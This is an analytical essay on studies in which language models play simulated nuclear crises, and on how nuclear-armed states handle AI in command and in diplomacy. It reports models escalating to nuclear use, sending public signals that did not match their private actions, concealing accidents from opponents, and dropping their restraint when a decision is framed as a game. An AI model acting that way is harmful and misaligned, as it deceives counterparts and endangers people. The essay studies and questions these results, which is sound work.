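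*Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early game used to test GPT-3.5, GPT-4, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, Claude 2 and Llama 2. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases to nuclear use. In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario shifted the models' answers.

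### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a much more detailed simulation with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had more warheads and better technology, and the other had a much larger army. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Four of the seven scenarios had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the others could run to 40.

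On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time and chose from 30 actions: eight concessions, a return of all forces to their starting positions, eleven kinds of diplomatic, economic or conventional pressure, and ten nuclear steps. Payne scored each action, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

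The side that took the higher-scoring action usually gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Payne also added accidents, which gave a nuclear action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme. Only the side that suffered the accident knew it was unintended.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
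| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached the level of threatening cities | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | None | 2, both by accident | 1, by choice |
| Actions that matched its public signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |

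*From Payne. Wins exclude games in which a model played itself.*

### Whether threats worked

Payne counted 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". Opponents took a less extreme action on the next turn after 77 of them (27 per cent), and otherwise held steady or escalated. They did so after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear actions, a similar rate of de-escalation. For actions at the level of a tactical nuclear strike or above, Payne gives a rate of 18 per cent in his main text and 14 per cent (4 of 28) in an appendix. He concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance.

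Payne's figures support a weaker conclusion. The 208 failures combine opponents that escalated with opponents that carried on as before, which can be a form of compliance. In one game, Claude threatened an overwhelming response to any nuclear launch against its territory. An opponent that kept fighting with conventional weapons and never launched would count as a failure, although the threat might have deterred a launch. Payne also doesn't report how often opponents stepped down when nobody had threatened them. A rate of 15 per cent would mean that threats helped, while a rate of 40 per cent would mean that they backfired.

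GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, so the overall rate mostly reflects how opponents treated one model. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often issued a warning and then acted mildly, and its opponents learned to ignore it. Payne reports that it lost these games despite having 57 per cent of the two sides' combined nuclear strength. This is consistent with Schelling's view that a threat needs credibility as well as capability, but the evidence is limited to four defeats.

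Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, and they reached the nuclear options by turn 4 and one side had won by turn 7. But GPT-5.2's two sides rated each other just as credible, and their game lasted all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. Gemini's two sides had little credibility with each other, yet they turned to nuclear options on the first turn. Two of the three games therefore count against his conclusion.

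In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight concessions, even a symbolic gesture of restraint, though a losing model might fight less hard. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which models chose 45 times.

### How often the models used nuclear weapons

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games, and the level of threatening to destroy cities in 16. Panda and Reddie (2026) recount in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the results led to headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI. The figure of 20 may overstate actual use, because Payne's category includes every action that scores above a tactical strike, and some of those actions are only threats. He notes three occasions on which a side threatened cities before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

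All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme action, and an accident turned it into an attack on cities. Accidents could only make an action more extreme, never less. An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, focuses on how Payne designed and interpreted this rule.

How the models handled accidents may matter more than the number of wars. Accidents occurred in 18 games, and although the prompts invited models to consider telling the other side, none did. Opponents then treated the accidents as deliberate aggression, the mistake that hotlines between real governments are meant to prevent.

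### The effect of a deadline

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a scenario had a deadline. In games without a deadline, its most extreme action had a median score of 175, which represents moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. The median was 900 in games with a deadline, and GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in all of them. In one such game, a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on turn 15, the last turn. Its stated reasoning was that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". It carried out a tactical nuclear strike and won.

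The pattern of wins is unlikely to be due to chance. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games against other models, all six would have been in deadline games only 3 per cent of the time. But the scenarios also differed in other ways, and some of those with deadlines warned of an imminent nuclear attack or a plot to overthrow the government. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, though he points out that each model behaved consistently across scenarios. In the mineral contest, GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in both of its games even though national survival was not at stake, which supports his point.

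An ultimatum to disarm would also set a deadline, after which the target could expect to be helpless. GPT-5.2's behaviour resembles the logic of preventive attack, which is a reason to worry about a model advising the target. It is weak evidence of how the target's leaders would behave, because the model learned from texts that include decades of writing about this logic.

### Whether the rules favoured escalation

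Payne's scoring gave neither side anything to gain from a settlement. A side that made a concession lost ground whenever its opponent did something more extreme, and no rule rewarded the concession later. Every point one side gained was a point the other lost. Fearon expects rivals to bargain because war is destructive, but in this game fighting wore down armed forces without any modelled damage to cities. A side could win with a nuclear attack, and the game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn.

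The prompts also encouraged escalation. According to one, whoever struck first would probably survive, and failing to act meant "certain destruction". According to another, backing down would cause allies to defect. According to a third, the side with more territory at the deadline would take everything.

These incentives do not explain every choice. Returning forces to their starting positions also lost ground, and GPT-5.2 often held back in open-ended games that it was losing. But the scoring may be enough to explain why no model made a concession. Payne suggests that training might have taught models to escalate but not to capitulate. Testing this would require a game in which capitulating sometimes improved a model's score.

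Payne answers the related objection that the Cold War setting primed the models to behave aggressively. He replies that each model kept its own style while playing both sides, and that the three models behaved very differently in the same setting. He also says that if Cold War cues had determined the models' behavior, he would have expected careful crisis management. This shows that the setting did not dictate the result, but it could still have made all three models more aggressive by different amounts. The obvious way to test this would be to run games without the Cold War setting.

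Other games have had similar problems. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes a contest in which the prompt opens by naming nuclear and military victory as the ways to win, and mentions peace only as a way to force a draw. The paper describes this as a plausible contributor to the lopsided results. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the outcome depends on what a designer wants to test. If a game is about restoring peace after nuclear use, for example, someone in it has to use a nuclear weapon first.

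A model may also behave differently because it interprets the task as a game. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models answered when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game. Restraint that disappears in a game might remain when a real official asks for advice, although an official could also describe a real crisis as a game to get an answer.

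### Different games, different results

Touchent's scenario comes closer than Payne's to a decisive strategic advantage. Only one country has nuclear weapons, its rival cannot retaliate, and in the prompt its leaders expect to win. After nine rounds of rising tension, the model advises on the last round. In one version, the nuclear-armed country is already certain to win because it controls 55 per cent of a disputed resource and its rival only 10 per cent. With an English prompt, GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in all 30 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

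Small changes to the instructions greatly changed how often Sonnet launched. Its launch rate was 40 per cent with the English prompt, but it never launched with the same prompt in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt, the rate rose to 93 per cent; with an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37 per cent. A single launch rate is therefore weak evidence about a model unless it is reported with the exact prompt.

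League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, first simulated a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries. The AI players held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war over several turns. This surprised League and Dawson, who had expected escalation after reading Rivera's and Payne's results. They then raised the stakes by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The first game is only one case, but it shows that models do not go to war in every simulated crisis.

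Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the AI company Scale AI, used single questions instead of a continuing game. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country the model was advising, and repeated every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time and threatening to use them 8 to 22 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

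These rates look far lower than Payne's partly because he counts games and Jensen and colleagues count answers. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 31 choices across both sides. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half the games would include at least one strike. Payne counted 28 choices of tactical nuclear use or above outside the last turns of games, or about 4 per cent of all choices in the tournament. Even if both sides had made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the share would be only about 11 per cent.

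The models' answers also varied when the same question was repeated. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear response in others. Payne's 21 games are a very small sample if single choices vary this much. He acknowledges that they cannot give robust statistical confidence for all his findings, and that newer models might behave differently. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released more capable models since then.

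### Models as advisers and negotiators

In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". He is more concerned about models that advise human strategists and shape their discussions, which some already do. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Those statements still allow AI to draft the options.

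The arms control questions that Jensen and colleagues put to language models are the most relevant to a state under pressure to limit its arsenal. The models had to advise a government either to cooperate with an agreement or to refuse. GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, recommended refusing 72 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69 per cent, while GPT-5.2 recommended cooperating 56 per cent of the time. In a small rerun, the researchers let models reject both options and propose their own. The models did this in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing cooperation with conditions attached. Models may therefore have recommended refusal partly because the original choices did not include conditional cooperation.

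The models' advice also varied by country. On average across models, 31 per cent of crisis answers recommended a nuclear threat or strike when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when it advised the United States. This could be a bias from training or reflect real differences in doctrine and military strength. If governments relied on such advice, a demand that seemed safe on the advice Washington received might prompt a much more dangerous recommendation in Pyongyang. Leaders could reject the recommendation, as the cadets in the aircraft experiment usually did when a machine gave them bad advice.

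None of these simulations tested how a state would respond to a rival with an AI lead. Payne's players fought over territory, and neither side's AI could find the other's submarines or stop its missiles. The players also had no voters, generals or families to consider. The closest thing to an AI lead in the tournament was that some models predicted better than others. Claude's forecasts of its opponents' moves were off by 85 points on average, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini, and Claude won the most games. But it lost all three of its games against GPT-5.2 that had a deadline. In one of them, GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won on the same turn that Claude judged that it was close to total victory and that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening.

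## What nuclear-armed states have done and agreed so far

There is no public evidence that any nuclear-armed state lets AI decide whether to launch. Governments keep most of their other uses of AI in nuclear forces secret, so outsiders have to rely on official speeches, policy documents and what they know of older automated systems.

### AI in warning and command

The United States has disclosed the most. In an interview with War on the Rocks (2026), the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp described nuclear AI as "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department is still working on using AI to protect nuclear command networks from hackers, but it is mainly interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. It used AI for planning and intelligence analysis in its operations against Iran. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said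 in 2024 that AI should help leaders absorb information faster but must never make nuclear decisions for them.

Nuclear forces used automation long before modern AI. Once a person activated the American Emergency Action Message system, it passed the launch order to commanders automatically (Horowitz, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*). Accounts of Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand", differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

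Russia has shown more interest than the United States in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Besides the Poseidon torpedo, Russian sources have discussed an uncrewed bomber that could enter service after 2040. The American general in charge of bombers said in 2016 that he wanted people aboard the new B-21, particularly for nuclear missions. China is the hardest to assess. Its early-warning satellites need software to recognise a launch, but it has not disclosed whether that software uses machine learning. Claims that Moscow or Beijing has already handed launch decisions to AI are speculation.

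### Why most alarms would be false

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched a missile and then four more. Petrov, the officer who judged the warning false, thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile exhaust.

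Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose an attack is under way in one of every million readings, and the detector detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm once in every 100,000 readings. A billion readings would include about 1,000 attacks, and the detector would detect 999 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore be real about 9 per cent of the time (999/10,999).

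| Chance of an attack before the alarm | Chance the alarm is real, with one false alarm in 100,000 readings | With one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| One in a million | 9% | 50% |
| One in 1,000 | 99% | 99.9% |

*Calculated for a detector that recognises 99.9% of real attacks.*

A one-in-a-million chance of attack is high for a system that takes a reading every minute, because it implies a real attack about every two years. The first row is more realistic in calm times. The last row represents a severe crisis, in which the same alarm would almost certainly be real. But leaders can only estimate how likely an attack was before the alarm. If they put the chance at one in 1,000 when it is really one in a million, they will be 99 per cent sure the alarm is real when the actual chance is 9 per cent.

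A second sensor helps a great deal if it fails for different reasons than the first. In the middle row, if an equally accurate radar detected nothing when missiles should have been in view, the chance of a real attack would fall from 9 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. But waiting for the radar takes time, because it can't detect missiles until they rise above its horizon.

AI could reduce false alarms, and Horowitz argues that recognising launches faster could give leaders more time to think. But developers would have to train such a system largely on simulated attacks, since there are no real ones to learn from. They have plenty of readings from quiet periods and some from missile tests, but these are a poor guide to how the system would perform if an enemy tried to deceive it. Horowitz also worries that a government that trusted its software completely might cut the number of watch officers,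 leaving nobody in Petrov's position to doubt it.

### Promises of human control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France declared in a paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference that humans would stay in control of nuclear decisions. In its Nuclear Posture Review that year, the United States also promised to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and advice that reach a president before any decision.

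Later commitments have mostly been narrower. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that China's official summary made the same point. It was the first time the two countries had agreed on anything involving both AI and nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later called it "a breaking of the seal", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

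A month after Lima, Congress put a similar principle into Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025. The section states a policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, or the checks that confirm an order is genuine. The policy applies only to the United States, and a later Congress could repeal it.

Votes at the United Nations have been less encouraging. In December 2024 the General Assembly passed a general resolution on military AI by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Only Russia and North Korea opposed it. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, but the United States and Russia both voted against it. Since American policy already required human control, the American vote probably reflects reluctance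 to accept UN rules on nuclear forces more than a wish to automate them.

About sixty countries support a US-drafted political declaration on responsible military AI. The first version, in February 2023, included a provision on human control of nuclear weapons, but this provision was not in the version that other governments endorsed that November.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI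 In Military Situations*, 2026).

Bessent's version is broader than the Lima statement because it also covers conventional weapons. But it is vaguer, because a human can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, and nobody has defined "major". Neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

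### What the promises leave open

Suppose a warning centre's AI estimates a 99 per cent chance of an incoming attack and ranks three possible responses for a president, who has six minutes left and chooses the top-ranked one. This is consistent with the Lima statement because a human made the decision, even if the software assumed a severe crisis and the true chance was 9 per cent. The 2022 American promise comes closest to covering this case, but a human who only passed on the software's estimate might satisfy it.

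None of these commitments includes inspections. A rival could not easily tell whether a state was keeping its promise, because the evidence would be inside the state's most secret computers. Perry World House says governments have readily disavowed the idea of an algorithm that launches weapons by itself, but have not yet formally committed to renouncing it.

The promises also cover only how a state decides to fire its own nuclear weapons, and do not stop it from using AI to find another state's submarines, track its mobile missiles or break into its command network. China could therefore trust the American promise completely and still fear for its ability to retaliate.

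### Whether fear of AI is driving nuclear policy

Several nuclear-armed states have built more weapons, hidden them better or refused limits, as we would expect if they believed that a rival's AI was about to neutralise their arsenals. But their reasons usually have little to do with AI.

Perry World House attributes the failure to extend New START mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and American doubts that a capped arsenal could deter both Russia and a growing China. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine.

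China's build-up is harder to explain, because its government says little about it. In 2023 the Pentagon estimated that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030. It now has more than 600. In July 2026 China tested a missile over the Pacific, only its third such test, after one in the 1980s and one in 2024. China says it keeps a minimal deterrent and would never use nuclear weapons first. Chinese academics have told American counterparts that Western assessments are exaggerated.

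Chinese scholars have offered several explanations for the growth of China's arsenal. Wu Riqiang, who modelled hypothetical attacks on China's forces in a 2020 article, found that China had long relied on an attacker's uncertainty about whether any Chinese missiles would survive. Better sensors and missile defences would make that riskier. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment puts more weight on politics, arguing that Chinese leaders see a larger arsenal as a way to make the United States accept China's rise. AI could be one of several threats in Wu's account, but the timing suggests that it was not the main one. Analysts found China's new silo fields in 2021, so planning must have begun well before the recent advances in AI.

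France announced in March 2026 that it would increase its arsenal. President Emmanuel Macron presented the increase as part of a "forward deterrence" policy to strengthen the security of other European countries. France relies mainly on submarines, so AI is not an obvious motive.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, even though its chair had reduced the draft to the treaty's most basic principles. The two previous conferences also failed, in 2015 over a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction and in 2022 over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station, so AI is not needed to explain the 2026 failure.

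Missile defence is the clearest case of governments objecting to a technology because it threatens their deterrent. In May 2025 China and Russia accused the United States of raising the risk of nuclear war. They objected to American alliances, the Golden Dome missile defence plan and the sharing of nuclear technology, according to Liu in the South China Morning Post. In May 2026 they said Golden Dome threatened strategic stability, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026). Their joint statement warned of "serious negative consequences for international security", the South China Morning Post reports.

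Russian fears of this kind are long-standing and did not begin with AI. In 2018 Putin presented Poseidon and other new weapons as a response to American missile defences and to Washington's withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty that limited such defences. In 2017 the Russian analysts Alexei Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov wrote that their military feared a conventional attack from air and space that could cripple Russian nuclear forces. AI could make such an attack more effective.

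These cases support the prediction that states respond when they think their deterrent is in danger, but they are weak evidence about AI, partly because a government that feared American AI might not want to admit it. Silo construction is also ambiguous, because a state might build more silos either to rely on numbers if it expected satellites to track its mobile missiles, or simply to get a bigger arsenal quickly. New spending on decoys, quieter submarines or backup communications, together with official warnings about AI, would be stronger evidence, but much of that spending would be secret.

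### The three-power summit

Trump has openly asked for nuclear concessions. He wants a new agreement with both Russia and China, and calls his aim "denuclearization". The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* reports that the United States gave the two countries detailed proposals in 2026 on possible first steps, but that few details of Trump's larger idea are known. On 19 November, Trump met Putin and Xi in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries' leaders.

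In the White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), Trump, Putin and Xi promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The five original nuclear powers had used the same words in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats. Lotz's *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (2026) reports that the new declaration contained no specific reductions and no timetable for negotiations. Putin acknowledged that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

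China had little reason to accept a limit because its arsenal is much smaller than that of either the United States or Russia, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China insists that both countries make substantial cuts first. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Xi did propose regular high-level meetings and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis. These would be useful, but they do not involve giving up or limiting any weapons.

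The United States led in AI when it made this request, but there is no public sign that it used its lead to press for a concession. It did not offer China better chips in return for a cap on warheads. In the week of the summit, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said China had placed few orders even for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it may buy under licence, because it was trying to develop its own chips. That preference for self-reliance suggests that an offer of American chips would have had limited appeal.

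### Talks between the United States and China on AI

The two governments have discussed AI separately from nuclear arms control, and mostly without mentioning nuclear weapons.

| Meeting | Result on AI | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | First formal talks, with no agreement | Launch decisions apparently not discussed |
| Lima, November 2024 | Statement on human control | The subject of the statement |
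| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to begin a regular dialogue | Not named |
| Washington, September 2026 | Dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Not named |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans to be involved in major military actions | Not named |

*Based on official statements and press reports.*

The Geneva talks went badly. Participants told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. Sullivan said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. Bargaining theory would predict this suspicion from the side that is behind, since a limit agreed now could preserve its rival's lead.

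US and Chinese interest in AI talks revived in spring 2026, after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. In May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to begin an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (AFP, *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, 2026). Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

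In September the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue after the Trump administration's preferred name for the technology. The agreement also includes a channel for incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. It has no enforcement or verification, so War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats it as a confidence-building measure instead of arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals less secretive and help them avoid accidental escalation.

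The agenda Bessent described before the Shenzhen meeting included ways to test advanced models before release, keeping human judgement in command, and having the US and China alert each other to serious incidents. He also hoped to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nuclear command could fit under both human judgement and incident alerts, but he did not mention it.

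Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to deal mainly with events such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers or shutting down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thought that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Such a channel could prevent what happened in Payne's simulated crises, where no language model disclosed an accident to its opponent. But a government might hesitate to report a weakness in its command network.

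Chris McGuire, a former American official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the United States and China can agree on. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A state in that position has reason to avoid both a binding limit on AI and a nuclear concession, because it may get better terms later. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

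### How much danger analysts see

Horowitz considers many fears about nuclear AI exaggerated, because they assume that armed forces will act against their own interests. Commanders want weapons that work and that they control, leaders dislike giving up choices in a crisis, and armed forces test new systems strictly. He accepts that these habits may fail, and says there is still too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability.

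Horowitz expects the danger to change over time. When a technology is new, people may trust it too much, and a nuclear force could believe a false alarm. After some accidents they may trust it too little, as Union generals did in the American Civil War when they preferred muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loaders. A nuclear force could then ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. With experience, people's trust comes to match the technology's performance. Horowitz thinks the risk is greatest when states are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system whose reliability problems remain unsolved.

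Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might be tempted to automate because they doubt their ability to retaliate. He also says that autocrats who distrust their own officers may like machines because they cannot join a coup. So far, however, Pakistan appears to store its warheads separately, so people would have to assemble the weapons before any automated launch. Russia is interested in uncrewed nuclear weapons even though its large and varied arsenal gives it less reason to doubt its ability to retaliate. Horowitz attributes this interest to Russia's weakness in conventional forces, which could make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war.

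Scharre and Depp see modest progress on human control and regard China's 2024 commitment as a valuable first step, with much still to do. Perry World House is more optimistic about what could follow, arguing that concern about AI has created momentum for cooperation that traditional arms control has lost. It is looking for measures that Beijing might accept. Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the 1972 deal between the American and Soviet navies to avoid dangerous encounters at sea.

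Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the Shenzhen declaration's words on nuclear war but wants "action on disarmament diplomacy". He said the meeting could at best begin a process that eventually leads to sustained talks on reducing arsenals.
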